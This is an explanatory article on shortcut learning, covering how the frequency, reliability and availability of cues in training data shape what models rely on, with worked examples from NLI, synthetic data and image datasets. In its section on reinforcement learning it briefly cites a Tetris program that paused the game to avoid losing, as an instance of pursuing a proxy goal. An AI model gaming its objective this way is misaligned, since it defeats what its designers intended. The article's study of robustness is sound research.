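# How the Frequency and Reliability of Cues in Training Data Predict What a Model Relies On

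## Cues, reliability, frequency and availability: the terms and the basic experiment

A machine-learning model can usually get its training examples right in more than one way. It may learn to use a regularity that its designers didn't intend, one that works on the training data but fails when conditions change. Researchers call this shortcut learning. To find out when it happens, they control how often each regularity appears in the training data and how well it predicts the correct answer, then test the trained model on inputs where the regularities predict different answers.

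A much-studied case comes from natural language inference, where a model must judge whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied models trained on MNLI, a crowdsourced collection of 392,702 sentence pairs labeled entailment, neutral or contradiction. They suspected that the models made little use of meaning and relied mostly on word overlap, predicting entailment when every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. Of the MNLI pairs with complete overlap, 2,158 were labeled entailment and 261 were not, so this rule is right 89% of the time it applies, although only a third of all MNLI pairs are labeled entailment. A recount by Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, gave 2,139 out of 2,380, or 90%.

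To test the suspicion, McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a set of 30,000 pairs generated from templates, half of which break the rule. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but does not entail it. BERT, a Google language model then among the best at this task, scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. On the HANS pairs that target word overlap, it got 95% right when the answer was entailment and 16% right when it was not, where guessing would give 50%. It got none right on pairs that simply swapped subject and object. Crowd workers also found HANS hard, but they did about equally well on the two kinds of pair (75% and 77% correct), so the sentences themselves do not explain the gap between BERT's scores.

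These are old models, and later ones did better on the same data. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) trained several on MNLI for up to 20 passes. The smaller BERT reached 62.5% on HANS overall, and RoBERTa-large, a bigger model pretrained on about ten times as much text, reached 77.1%. Both were trained on the same 261 or so counterexamples, so the statistics of MNLI don't explain the difference between their scores.

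### The terms

A *cue*, which papers usually call a "feature", is any property of an input that a model could use to choose its output. The *intended cue* is the one the designer wants the model to use, here the relation between the meanings of the two sentences. A *shortcut cue*, here word overlap, occurs with the intended cue in training but may not do so later. Many papers call such a cue "spurious". Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, treat "spurious" and "shortcut" as near-synonyms, though "spurious" tends to refer to accidents of a badly built dataset and "shortcut" to cues that a model learns to use easily. According to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), most people use both terms informally.

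People decide which cues count as intended, and they can disagree, because nothing in the data marks a cue as intended. *Competency Problems* (2021) assumes that in a language-understanding task, no single word should carry information about the label on its own. This assumption suits inference reasonably well but is a poor fit for film reviews, where "dreadful" predicts a negative review for a good reason. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), a study of shortcuts in text classifiers, accordingly treats sentiment words as part of what a sentiment task measures.

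*Frequency* is how often a cue appears in the training data, as a count or as a share. *Reliability*, which papers often call "predictivity", is how well the cue indicates the correct label. In MNLI, complete word overlap has a reliability of about 90% and a frequency of 0.6%. The frequency depends on how exactly the cue is defined. Tu and colleagues counted 727 complete-overlap pairs without entailment, while McCoy and colleagues counted 261, presumably because the two groups matched words differently. Neither count includes pairs with nearly complete overlap, which may well influence a model in the same way.

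*Availability* is how easily a model can extract and use a cue, regardless of how reliable the cue is. A background that fills most of a photograph is more available than a small object in front of it. Researchers have several formal measures of availability, but it takes care to keep them separate from reliability. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), for example, the measured availability of a shortcut rose when the experimenters made the shortcut agree with the true label more often.

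*Reliance* is the extent to which a cue determines the model's output. Frequency and reliability are properties of the data, while reliance is a property of the trained model and doesn't always match them. Ravuru and Srivastava found a pattern in MNLI (roughly, "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis) that multiplied the odds of one label by ten. When they had a language model remove the pattern from sentence pairs while preserving how the two sentences' meanings were related, the predictions of BERT and RoBERTa hardly changed, so neither model was using the pattern.

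Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) popularized the name *shortcut learning* in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, applying it to a range of failures that researchers had described under names such as dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. In their simplest example, they trained a simple network to classify pictures of stars and moons. The stars in the training pictures were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network easily classified new pictures with the same positions, but did no better than chance once the positions no longer matched, because it had learned location and ignored shape. They also cite evidence of a *simplicity bias*, the tendency of training to settle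 on simple rules even when more complex ones fit as well or better.

### The four cells and the conflict test

Suppose a task has two possible answers, positive and negative, and the correct answer is positive exactly when the intended cue is present. If there is also one shortcut cue, every example falls into one of four cells, depending on whether each cue is present or absent.

| | Shortcut cue present | Shortcut cue absent |
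|---|---|---|
| **Intended cue present** (correct answer: positive) | both | intended only |
| **Intended cue absent** (correct answer: negative) | shortcut only | neither |

A *conflict test* uses inputs from the two cells where only one cue is present, so the cues predict different answers. In the "both" and "neither" cells they predict the same answer, and a correct output doesn't show which cue the model follows. The HANS pairs without entailment are shortcut-only inputs, and BERT's 84% error rate on the overlap pairs measures its reliance on overlap.

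Testing both conflict cells helps because a model that answers "negative" to everything scores perfectly on shortcut-only inputs without having learned anything, but fails on intended-only inputs. Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, found a milder form of this problem in small networks trained on number sequences. Extra shortcut-only training examples improved accuracy on shortcut-only inputs but had no significant effect on intended-only ones, so the networks were learning to ignore the shortcut but not to use the intended cue.

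If both conflict cells are empty in the training data, no example contradicts the shortcut. Zhang and Pavlick trained Llama-2-7B, an open language model from Meta, on such a set, where every entailment pair had complete overlap and no other pair did. During training, the model's accuracy on overlapping pairs without entailment fell towards zero.

The method also works for answers that are not yes or no. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on 200 sums of the form f(*y* − 2, *y* + 2) = *y*. Two rules fit every sum: add 2 to the first number, or subtract 2 from the second. The question f(17, 5) separates the rules, since the first gives 19 and the second gives 3. On questions like this, the model followed the first number 65.3% of the time and the second 34.7%. The two cues were equally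 frequent and equally reliable, so something else caused the preference. It could be position or script, which the test doesn't separate because the first number was always in Chinese numerals and the second in English words.

In another experiment, Gao and colleagues gave the model synthetic medical cases with five possible diagnoses. Some cases contained an early suggestion that added no clinical evidence. In training, the suggestion was correct in 70% of the cases that had one, often enough to be worth following. The trained model scored 65.8% on test cases without a suggestion and 37.0% on the same cases with a misleading one. Since the clinical evidence was identical, the drop of nearly 29 points is an estimate of how much the model relied on the suggestion.

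### Telling frequency from reliability

The everyday phrase "strong correlation" doesn't distinguish between a cue's frequency and its reliability. Two made-up training sets show the difference. Each has 1,000 examples, 450 of them positive.

| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues | 450 | 45 |
| Shortcut only | 100 | 10 |
| Intended only | 0 | 405 |
| Neither | 450 | 540 |
| Frequency of the shortcut | 550 (55%) | 55 (5.5%) |
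| Reliability when it appears | 450/550 = 82% | 45/55 = 82% |
| Accuracy of "positive if and only if the shortcut is present" | 90% | 58.5% |

When the shortcut appears, it is right equally often in A and B, but using it improves accuracy much more in A. Always answering "negative" scores 55% in both sets, and the shortcut rule adds 35 points to that in A and 3.5 in B. Training reduces error, and learning the shortcut removes most of the error in A.

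B also has 405 examples where the intended cue appears alone. A has none, so every positive example in A contains the shortcut.

Published measures mix these quantities in different ways, and it is easy to compare two studies that measured different things:

- Ravuru and Srivastava report *precision*, which is 82% in both datasets, and *coverage*, the share of a label's examples that have the cue, which is 100% in A and 10% in B.
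- Hermann and colleagues define predictivity over all examples, so that the absence of a cue counts as pointing to "negative". That gives 90% for A and 58.5% for B.
- Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, use the share of all training examples that are shortcut-only: 10% in A, 1% in B.
- The test for suspicious words from *Competency Problems*, which *CKBP v2* (2023) writes out, is z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n). Here n is the number of examples with the cue, p̂ is the share of them that have the label, and p₀ is the label's share overall. With p₀ = 0.45, z comes to 17.4 for A and 5.5 for B.

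The z-score rises with the square root of the count. It is used to test whether an association could be due to chance, and neither of these plausibly is. It doesn't predict how much a model will rely on either one.

A simple linear model gives a baseline for whether frequency should matter once there is plenty of data. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyzes a classifier that adds up weighted cues, each of which takes one of two values on every input and errs independently of the others. With unlimited data, a cue that is right with probability ρ contributes log(ρ/(1 − ρ)) to the total, which is 1.5 for a cue that is right 82% of the time, 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%. These numbers depend only on reliability, so ten copies of the dataset would leave them unchanged. When one shortcut conflicts with the intended cue, the classifier always follows the more reliable of the two, but two shortcuts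 at 82% (3.0 together) can outweigh an intended cue at 90%.

The formula fails when no training example contradicts any cue, because the log-odds become infinite. Alavi shows that gradient descent (the standard training procedure) then weights each cue in proportion to its numerical size in the input, which is one simple form of availability, so the linear model stops tracking reliability. Networks with nonlinear layers can also depart from the baseline when some examples do contradict a cue. Hermann and colleagues got them to prefer a less reliable cue that was easier to extract.

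### What changes when researchers add counterexamples

A *counterexample* is a training example in which the shortcut cue points to the wrong answer. Adding counterexamples is the obvious way to discourage a shortcut, and many experiments vary how many they include. But adding them changes several things at once.

In a training set of 450 "both" and 450 "neither" examples, the shortcut is right every time. Adding 100 shortcut-only examples produces dataset A and lowers reliability from 100% to 82%. It also increases the training set from 900 to 1,000 examples, raises the shortcut's frequency from 50% to 55%, and lowers the share of positives from 50% to 45%. Adding 450 instead of 100 lowers reliability to 50% and the share of positives to one third. A model can then do better on shortcut-only inputs just by answering "negative" more often. In Alavi's linear model, a skew in the labels adds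 the constant log(π/(1 − π)) to the total, where π is the share of positives. This constant is −0.7 when π is one third.

The 2019 repair of BERT has the same ambiguity. McCoy and colleagues retrained it on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs built like those in HANS, and its accuracy on HANS rose to practically 100%. The new pairs, half of them counterexamples, raised the frequency of complete overlap from 0.6% of the training set to nearly 8%, cut its reliability from 89% to about 53%, and increased the number of counterexamples from 261 to more than 15,000. The experiment shows that BERT could learn the distinction, but not which of these changes caused the improvement. McCoy and colleagues left open how many counterexamples a model needs.

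One way to deal with this is statistical. Jha and colleagues trained 1,191 small networks with different numbers of the two kinds of counterexample, shortcut-only and intended-only, and controlled for label skew and training set size in their regressions. The other way is to build the control into the data. If the total, the number of positives and the number of examples with the shortcut all stay fixed, only one number in the four-cell table can vary freely. For example, changing a dataset from 450 "both" and 550 "neither" to 369 both, 81 shortcut only, 81 intended only and 469 neither lowers reliability from 100% to 82% without changing those three totals. This requires equal numbers of the two kinds of counterexample, which are often hard to get for real tasks. Jha and colleagues point out that templates can generate many overlapping sentences without entailment, but that entailment without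 overlap probably requires human writers.

Even a careful count of counterexamples can be misleading. Of the 261 counterexamples in MNLI, 133 have a negation in the premise that is missing from the hypothesis (for example, "I don't care" and "I care"). A model could handle these by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the first. Researchers who study counterexamples therefore have to report which quantity they varied and what they held fixed, and ideally what else the added examples have in common.

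### Training methods and linear probes

Developers first train a language model to predict large amounts of text, which is called pre-training, and then train it further for particular tasks or behavior. Where a cue can enter depends on the training method.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) continues a model's training on prompts paired with example answers. It raises the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in the example answer, usually without training the model to predict the prompt. Gao and colleagues trained their models this way. Here, a cue is a property of prompts that occurs with a certain kind of answer.

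*Preference optimization* trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. In its common form, direct preference optimization (DPO), training raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. A property that both answers share doesn't distinguish them, so a cue's relevant frequency is the share of pairs in which the answers differ on it. Such cues can be extremely reliable. Ravuru and Srivastava found that apologetic refusals predicted the label without exception in the safety portion of RewardBench2, a set of human preference comparisons.

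*Reinforcement learning* (RL) trains a model with rewards instead of example answers. The model acts, and training makes rewarded behavior more likely. Because the training examples come from the model's own behavior, the frequency of a cue can change during training. The counterpart of a shortcut cue is a *proxy goal*, which earns nearly the same reward as the intended goal in training but differs from it elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues mention a Tetris program that paused the game to avoid losing. A conflict test for goals puts the agent in a situation where the goal and its proxy require different actions. A language model's *values* are the considerations or opinions that its answers consistently favor, and a conflict test for them is a question on which two values would lead to different answers.

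To train a *linear probe*, researchers freeze the model, record its internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an output) for many inputs, and train a simple linear classifier to predict from those numbers whether a cue is present. A successful probe shows that the information is there in an easily readable form, but not that the model uses it. Lovering and colleagues start from the observation that probes recover syntax and meaning from pre-trained language models with high accuracy, yet the same models often follow superficial cues after fine-tuning. For example, other tests had shown that BERT could tell subjects from objects, but it scored zero on the HANS pairs that swapped the two.

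## Two cues in synthetic data: when the easier one beats the more reliable one

In the linear baseline above, a cue's weight depends only on its reliability, so two equally reliable cues should carry equal weight. Real networks don't follow this rule. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained image classifiers on pictures in which two properties of an object each determined the label exactly. After training, a linear probe could read color from the network much better than shape when those were the two properties, and shape better than texture when the properties were shape and texture. Probes of untrained networks gave the same ranking, so the preference was predictable before training.

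Hermann and Lampinen also trained networks on 32-bit strings that contained an easy cue and a hard one. A single linear layer could extract the easy cue from the first half of the string. The hard cue, in the second half, required XOR (checking whether exactly one of two bits is on), which no linear layer can compute. The hard cue was right 90% of the time, and the easy cue's reliability ranged from 50% to 100%. In some cases the easy cue suppressed the network's representation of the hard cue even when the easy cue was less reliable.

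A linear cue and an XOR cue differ in kind, though, so this experiment could not vary availability by degrees. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, came closer to doing so. In their synthetic images, networks relied more on whichever cue had the stronger signal and less noise, whether texture, shape or color. When an image contained two objects with opposing labels, the networks tended to classify it by the larger one. Hermann and colleagues then built a dataset generator with separate controls for reliability and availability.

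### The generator

Each example has a label *y*, which is +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers: *z*_c for the intended cue and *z*_s for the shortcut. Each number comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centered on +μ when *y* is +1 and on −μ when *y* is −1. The sign of the number is the cue's "vote" for a label. A cue's reliability ρ is the probability that its sign matches *y*, and this fixes the class mean:

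μ = √2 · erf⁻¹(2ρ − 1)

Here erf⁻¹ is the inverse error function, and μ is the point below which a share ρ of a standard normal distribution lies. The two cues have a correlation of 0.6 within each class, so they tend to deviate from their class means in the same direction.

The network doesn't receive these two numbers directly. It receives a list of 100 numbers,

*x* = α_s *w*_s *z*_s + α_c *w*_c *z*_c

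where *w*_s and *w*_c are random directions of length 1. The factor α is the cue's *amplification*. A large α stands for a cue that many parts of the input repeat, or one that varies over a wide range. The second control is *nesting*, η. The generator can pass a cue through η layers of a fixed random network before adding it to the input, and a model then has to undo those layers to recover the cue. Both controls leave the hidden numbers alone, so they don't affect reliability.

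### What an optimal classifier would do

Some use of the shortcut is justified because it carries information about the label. To test whether a network uses it too much, Hermann and colleagues compare the network with the best possible classifier, which is linear for these distributions.

Suppose the intended cue has a reliability of 0.9 and the shortcut 0.85. The formula gives class means of about 1.28 and 1.04. The optimal weights are the inverse of the covariance matrix times the vector of means, and with a correlation of 0.6 they are proportional to

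- 1.28 − 0.6 × 1.04 ≈ 0.66 for the intended cue
- 1.04 − 0.6 × 1.28 ≈ 0.27 for the shortcut

so the intended cue gets about 2.5 times the weight. This classifier is right 90.7% of the time. Using the intended cue alone gives 90%, so the shortcut is worth less than one percentage point.

The optimal weight of the shortcut falls quickly as it becomes less reliable:

| Reliability of the shortcut | Class mean | Optimal weight relative to the intended cue |
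|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.28 | 1.00 |
| 0.85 | 1.04 | 0.41 |
| 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| 0.70 | 0.52 | −0.25 |

The shortcut's weight turns negative below a reliability of about 0.78. In that range, the shortcut is more useful for measuring the noise it shares with the intended cue, which the classifier can then subtract, than as evidence about the label.

Amplifying the shortcut doesn't change the optimal classifier's decisions. If the shortcut becomes 64 times larger in the input, the classifier divides the shortcut's coefficient by 64. In the case above, the coefficient on the intended cue's direction is then about 158 times the coefficient on the shortcut's. A network has to learn these very unequal coefficients, normally starting from small random weights. If it ends up relying on the shortcut more than the optimal classifier does, the shortcut's reliability can't be the reason, because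 the optimal classifier already takes reliability into account.

### The reliance score

After training, Hermann and colleagues test the network on *n* = 900 probe inputs. These form a grid of 30 values of each cue, evenly spaced from −3μ to +3μ. The score is

reliance = (2/*n*) · ( |Σ ŷ · sign(*z*_s)| − |Σ ŷ · sign(*z*_c)| )

where ŷ is the network's decision. (For the score to lie between −1 and +1, as the paper says it does, ŷ has to be 1 for "positive" and 0 for "negative".) On half of the probes the cues have opposite signs, so the grid contains a conflict test. If the network gets all the other probes right, the score simplifies to 2*f* − 1, where *f* is the share of conflict probes on which it follows the shortcut. A network that always follows the shortcut scores +1, and one that never does scores −1.

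*Shortcut bias* is the network's reliance score minus the optimal classifier's. In the worked case, the optimal classifier follows the shortcut on about 16% of the conflict probes and scores about −0.7. One trained network, whose decision boundary the paper plots, has a bias of 0.53. It therefore follows the shortcut on roughly 27 percentage points more of the conflict probes than the optimal classifier does.

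A positive bias is a sign of excess reliance on the shortcut, but the network may still follow the intended cue most of the time. With reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.85, the bias has to exceed about 0.7 before the network follows the shortcut in most cases where the cues conflict.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) defines the excess without using an optimal classifier. It compares pairs of inputs that differ in one cue but not the other, and measures how often the model's answers and the true labels agree on whether the two inputs belong to the same class. This works for any dataset with known cues, but it counts all shortcut use that leads to errors as bias, even when the training data justified it.

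### What the networks learned

The standard network had eight layers of 128 ReLU units, which output zero for negative input and leave positive input unchanged. It trained for 100 passes over 3,200 examples with a squared-error loss. The reported scores are averages over ten runs.

When both cues had a reliability of 0.9, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they preferred the shortcut even when it was less reliable than the intended cue. Within-class correlations of 0.4 and 0.8 gave similar results. Neither amplification nor reliability alone therefore determined which cue the networks relied on.

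The bias also depended on the network's architecture. When the shortcut was amplified 64 times relative to the intended cue and reliability was 0.85, deeper networks had a larger bias on the same data. Another comparison varied only the type of hidden unit, with both cues at a reliability of 0.9 and an amplification ratio of 32. Networks with ReLU or tanh units, which are both nonlinear, were more biased than a network with linear units. A single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce a bias.

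Nesting had a similar effect to amplification. Hermann and colleagues amplified the two cues equally but passed the intended cue through additional random layers, and the networks preferred the shallower cue. This experiment had only three runs per setting. The comparison with the optimal classifier is also less fair to the networks, because the classifier received the hidden numbers directly and didn't have to undo any layers.

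### Linear models are unbiased only under some conditions

The linear networks in these experiments had little bias, as one would expect. The two classes overlap, so no linear classifier gets every example right, and squared error has a single best solution on the plane that the two cues span. That solution points in the same direction as the optimal classifier, and amplification can change only how fast a linear network reaches it.

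Without these conditions the result can change. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, on 1,000 examples with 300 input numbers each. One number was the label itself, the intended cue, which was always right. Another was a shortcut that was right 90% of the time and ten times as large. The other 298 were random noise. The model got every training example right, but when they reversed the shortcut so that it was right only 10% of the time, accuracy fell below 40%. Even 50,000 passes over the data didn't fix this.

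This happens because cross-entropy keeps falling as *margins* grow, where a margin is the distance by which the model gets an example right. On data that a linear model can separate perfectly, gradient descent therefore moves towards the solution that achieves a given minimum margin with the smallest weights. A shortcut ten times as large needs only a tenth of the weight to contribute the same margin. The shortcut gives the wrong answer on about 100 training examples, but the model can memorize those separately using the 298 noise inputs. It appears to have done so, because it was right only about 30% of the time on new examples where the shortcut pointed the wrong way. The usual explanation, that the model had too many parameters, doesn't apply because it had fewer parameters than training examples.

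Puli and colleagues prove that in this setting, a linear classifier with the same margin on every example must use only the intended cue, and they propose losses that encourage equal margins. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* argues that large margins don't fully explain why models rely on shortcuts. It finds that under a strong penalty on the size of the model's outputs, which is one way to control margins, training with cross-entropy approaches the solution for squared error, and that solution can still rely on shortcuts.

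The two results are compatible because the data differ. In Puli's data the intended cue takes exactly two values, so equal margins are possible. In the other paper the examples scatter around the centers of several clusters, and a linear model can't give them all the same margin.

### Object size and photographs

Hermann and colleagues tested whether amplification has a counterpart in images by varying the size of a shape. They drew a circle for the shortcut and a square for the intended cue, and the value of each cue set the color of its shape. The circle covered between 400 and about 2,000 of the image's 50,176 pixels, or 0.8% to 4%. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, from scratch. When the cues were equally reliable, the network's shortcut bias grew with the size of the circle. When the circle was four times its original size, the network was biased towards it even if it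 was less reliable than the square.

They then trained a network to tell waterbirds from land birds using Waterbirds, a dataset that pastes cut-out birds onto photographs of land or water. The bird matched the label in 99% of images, and they varied how often the background did. As the background became more reliable, the network did better on images where bird and background agreed and much worse on images where they conflicted. The accuracy of an optimal classifier with access to both cues would have changed far less. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, networks trained to predict the label "attractive" were similarly oversensitive to smiling.

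These comparisons don't isolate availability as cleanly as the synthetic ones. The optimal classifier is given the identity of the bird in each picture, while the network has to learn to recognize birds from about 1,200 images. If the network misidentified a tenth of them, the bird cue would be right only about 89% of the time, and it would make sense to rely on a background that was right 95% of the time. One could call this low availability, but it is also simply a shortage of training data.

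Direct changes to the images provide better evidence. The researchers trained at least 500 networks for each of three types of change. Networks classified conflicting images more accurately when the birds were enlarged, parts of the background were blanked out, or the background's color was removed. Enlarging the bird makes it easier to see but also covers more of the background, so that test combines two changes. The other two tests alter only the background.

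*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* measures a cue's availability in photographs by its overlap with the patterns that a network learns fastest, rather than inferring it from behavior. In handwritten digits with a patch in the corner, the patch's availability rose as its size increased from 1×1 to 7×7 pixels. On Waterbirds and CelebA, shortcuts had higher availability than the correct labels. However, the researchers identified those shortcuts from the trained network's predictions, which makes their high availability less surprising.

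### The kernel argument

Hermann and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why nonlinear networks should be biased and linear ones shouldn't. It uses the *neural tangent kernel*, a function of two inputs that measures how much a training step on one changes the network's output on the other. The argument goes as follows:

1. In a very wide two-layer network, the kernel hardly changes during training. One can then replace the network by kernel regression, in which the kernel determines how each training label influences each prediction.
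2. A kernel has a set of basic output patterns, its *eigenfunctions*, and predictions are combinations of them. To calculate them, the argument assumes that each class is tightly packed around its mean. All positive examples then sit close to the point *v* = (α_s μ_s, α_c μ_c), and all negative ones close to −*v*.
3. For a linear network, only one pattern matters, and it grows in proportion to how far an input lies in the direction of *v*. For a ReLU network, after a quadratic approximation of the kernel, a second pattern appears that has the same value for *x* and −*x*.
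4. Now rescale one cue slightly and measure the overlap between the old and new prediction functions, ignoring their overall size. The network's *sensitivity* to a cue is a derivative of this overlap with respect to the cue's scale. If the first derivatives are the same for both cues, compare the second, and so on.
5. With a single pattern, rescaling changes only the size of the output. The overlap stays at 1, so a linear network is equally sensitive to both cues at every order. With two patterns, rescaling changes the mixture. The sensitivities first differ at the ninth derivative, and the difference has the same sign as α_s²μ_s² − α_c²μ_c².

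A ReLU network should therefore be more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger product of amplification and class mean, so a cue's greater availability can make up for its lower reliability. In the worked case, the network should become more sensitive to the shortcut than to the intended cue once the shortcut's amplification is 1.28/1.04 ≈ 1.24 times the intended cue's. For a shortcut with a reliability of 0.7, the required factor is about 2.4.

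The theorem predicts which cue should have the advantage, but the ninth-derivative effect it identifies seems far too small to explain the biases in the experiments, such as the bias of 0.53. If the cues in the worked case start with equal amplification, doubling the shortcut's amplification lowers the overlap by less than one part in a million, and multiplying it by 64 lowers the overlap by about one part in a thousand.

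The assumption of tightly packed classes is also a problem. In the synthetic data, the standard deviation is 1 and the class means are 1.28 and 1.04, so the classes overlap heavily. If they were packed tightly around those means, both cues would be almost perfectly reliable. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* calls the assumption "somewhat risky" for real data, where examples are widely scattered. Li and colleagues add that this kind of analysis treats a network's internal features as fixed, so it can't describe how they develop during training. Because the argument covers only two layers, it also doesn't explain why depth increased the bias.

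### What the design leaves out

These experiments don't vary how often a cue appears. Every synthetic example contains both cues, and the training set always has 3,200 examples. The design can't show what happens when a cue appears in only 5% of the data, or when the same proportions hold in a much larger dataset.

Assuming that clusters are tightly packed hides the effect of frequency in the theory as well. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* derives the weight that a trained linear network gives to each cluster's direction when the cluster centers lie at right angles. If all clusters have the same variance σ² and their centers are at distance 1 from the origin, the weight is π/(σ² + π), where π is the cluster's share of the data. With σ² = 0.01, a cluster that makes up 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.98, and one that makes up 5% gets 0.83. With σ² = 1, the weights are 0.31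 and 0.05, so the larger cluster's weight is more than six times the smaller one's. In a small test with a two-layer ReLU network, the sizes of the clusters likewise shifted the decision boundary only when the clusters were spread out.

Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, varies both the amount of data and the architecture. Each cue is a string of *d* bits, and the label depends on whether the number of ones in a particular half of those bits is odd or even. The network has to learn which half matters. Longer strings make the cue less available, because there are 252 ways to choose half of 10 bits and 184,756 ways to choose half of 20. Randomly flipping labels makes the cue less reliable. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, did better than simple multilayer networks with unreliable cues but worse with complex ones, even when those were highly reliable. The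 Transformers also had about 35 times as many parameters and used different training settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

Paren also found that with a fixed number of training steps, more distinct examples could make a Transformer's final accuracy worse. Accuracy on the training data was low too, so the model was learning more slowly rather than memorizing. The effect weakened but didn't disappear when the number of steps grew with the dataset. The effect of the number of examples that contain a cue can therefore depend on how often the model sees each one.

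Hermann and colleagues address pre-training only briefly. They took a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, froze it, and trained only a new output layer on Waterbirds. Changes to the background still affected how much the model relied on the birds, though the researchers judged that pre-training had helped. The cues available to the new layer depend on what the frozen network already computes, so the amplification factor in the raw input no longer fully describes a cue's availability.

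Hermann and colleagues ran no experiments on language, where it isn't obvious what amplification would mean. A negation can be one short word in a long paragraph and still be easy for a pre-trained model to pick up. Researchers who work with language models therefore estimate a cue's availability by measuring how easily a probe can extract it from the model's internal representations.

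## Which cue is learned first, and whether later training corrects it

Hermann and colleagues measured how much their networks relied on each cue after training. A network usually learns an easy cue before a harder one, and learning the easy cue slows its learning of the harder one. Whether later training corrects the network's reliance on a shortcut depends mostly on the examples where the shortcut fails, which the network still gets wrong.

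### Why an easy cue slows the learning of a harder one

For two classes, cross-entropy is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−*m*)), where an example's margin *m* is the network's output times the label (+1 or −1). The example's contribution to each gradient step is proportional to 1/(1 + e^*m*). This weight is 0.5 at the start, when the margin is 0. Once the easy cue gives the example a margin of 3, the weight is about 0.05, so the example contributes less than a tenth as much as before to learning the harder cue.

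By contrast, the easy cue gives counterexamples a margin of −3, which raises their weight to 0.95. If they make up 10% of the data, they supply more than two thirds of the remaining gradient for the harder cue.

The name *gradient starvation* comes from Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), who introduced it in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* for an effect of frequency. In their setup, every positive example has one cue, a share λ of the positives also has a second, and no negative example has either. Both cues are therefore perfectly reliable. Suppose training stops once the network is at least 99.99% confident on every positive example. Its confidence on an input with only the second cue is then at most 99% if half of the positives had that cue, 72% if a tenth did, and 52% if one in a hundred did. The general bound is

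confidence ≤ 1 / (1 + e^(−λ*L*))

where *L* is the log-odds of the confidence at which training stops. Longer training raises this bound very slowly. For a cue that a tenth of the positives have, the bound reaches 99% only when the network's doubt about the other positives has fallen to about 10⁻²⁰. The proof covers a network with one hidden layer and makes strong assumptions about its initial weights.

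Tachet des Combes and colleagues brightened all the dogs and darkened all the cats in a set of photographs. A network trained on these photographs classified new ones altered the same way perfectly, but got only 43.2% of unaltered ones right. The researchers attribute this to frequency, since brightness was present in every picture and whiskers were not. But brightness is also much easier to extract, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of frequency from that of ease of extraction.

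Under the more general definition in Pezeshki and colleagues' *Gradient Starvation* (2020), one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens in networks wide enough for the neural tangent kernel to describe, when two features of unequal strength occur together in some of the examples. A feature's strength grows with its size and with the number of examples that have it, so it combines availability and frequency. The result is specific to cross-entropy, because with squared error such a network learns its main directions independently. Hermann and colleagues trained with squared error and still found a bias, so this kind of starvation can't be the only cause of excess reliance.

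As a remedy, Pezeshki and colleagues penalized large outputs instead of large weights. In CelebA, blond men made up 0.85% of the training pictures. A standard network classified hair color correctly for 40% of blond men, and the penalty raised this to 83%. The researchers tuned four settings to get that result.

Their other well-known test, on colored digits, is weaker evidence of starvation. The penalty improved accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4% when the colors were mostly reversed. But in training, color predicted the label 80% to 90% of the time, while the digit's shape predicted it only 75% of the time because of label noise. A classifier that weighted both cues optimally would therefore also have followed the color.

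### Simplicity bias

Two older experiments show how strong the preference for easy cues can be. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a cue's complexity by the number of linear pieces a classifier needs to make the best use of it. Each example in their main dataset had 50 numbers, and each number was a perfectly reliable cue to the example's class. For one of the numbers, a single threshold separated the classes. For each of the other 49, the classes alternated in five bands, so a classifier needed four linear pieces to separate them.

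After training, they shuffled some of the numbers between examples so that those numbers no longer carried useful information. The networks' accuracy fell to chance when the simple cue was shuffled, but did not change when all 49 complex cues were shuffled at once. When the simple cue was missing from the data, the networks reached 100% accuracy, so they could learn the complex cues.

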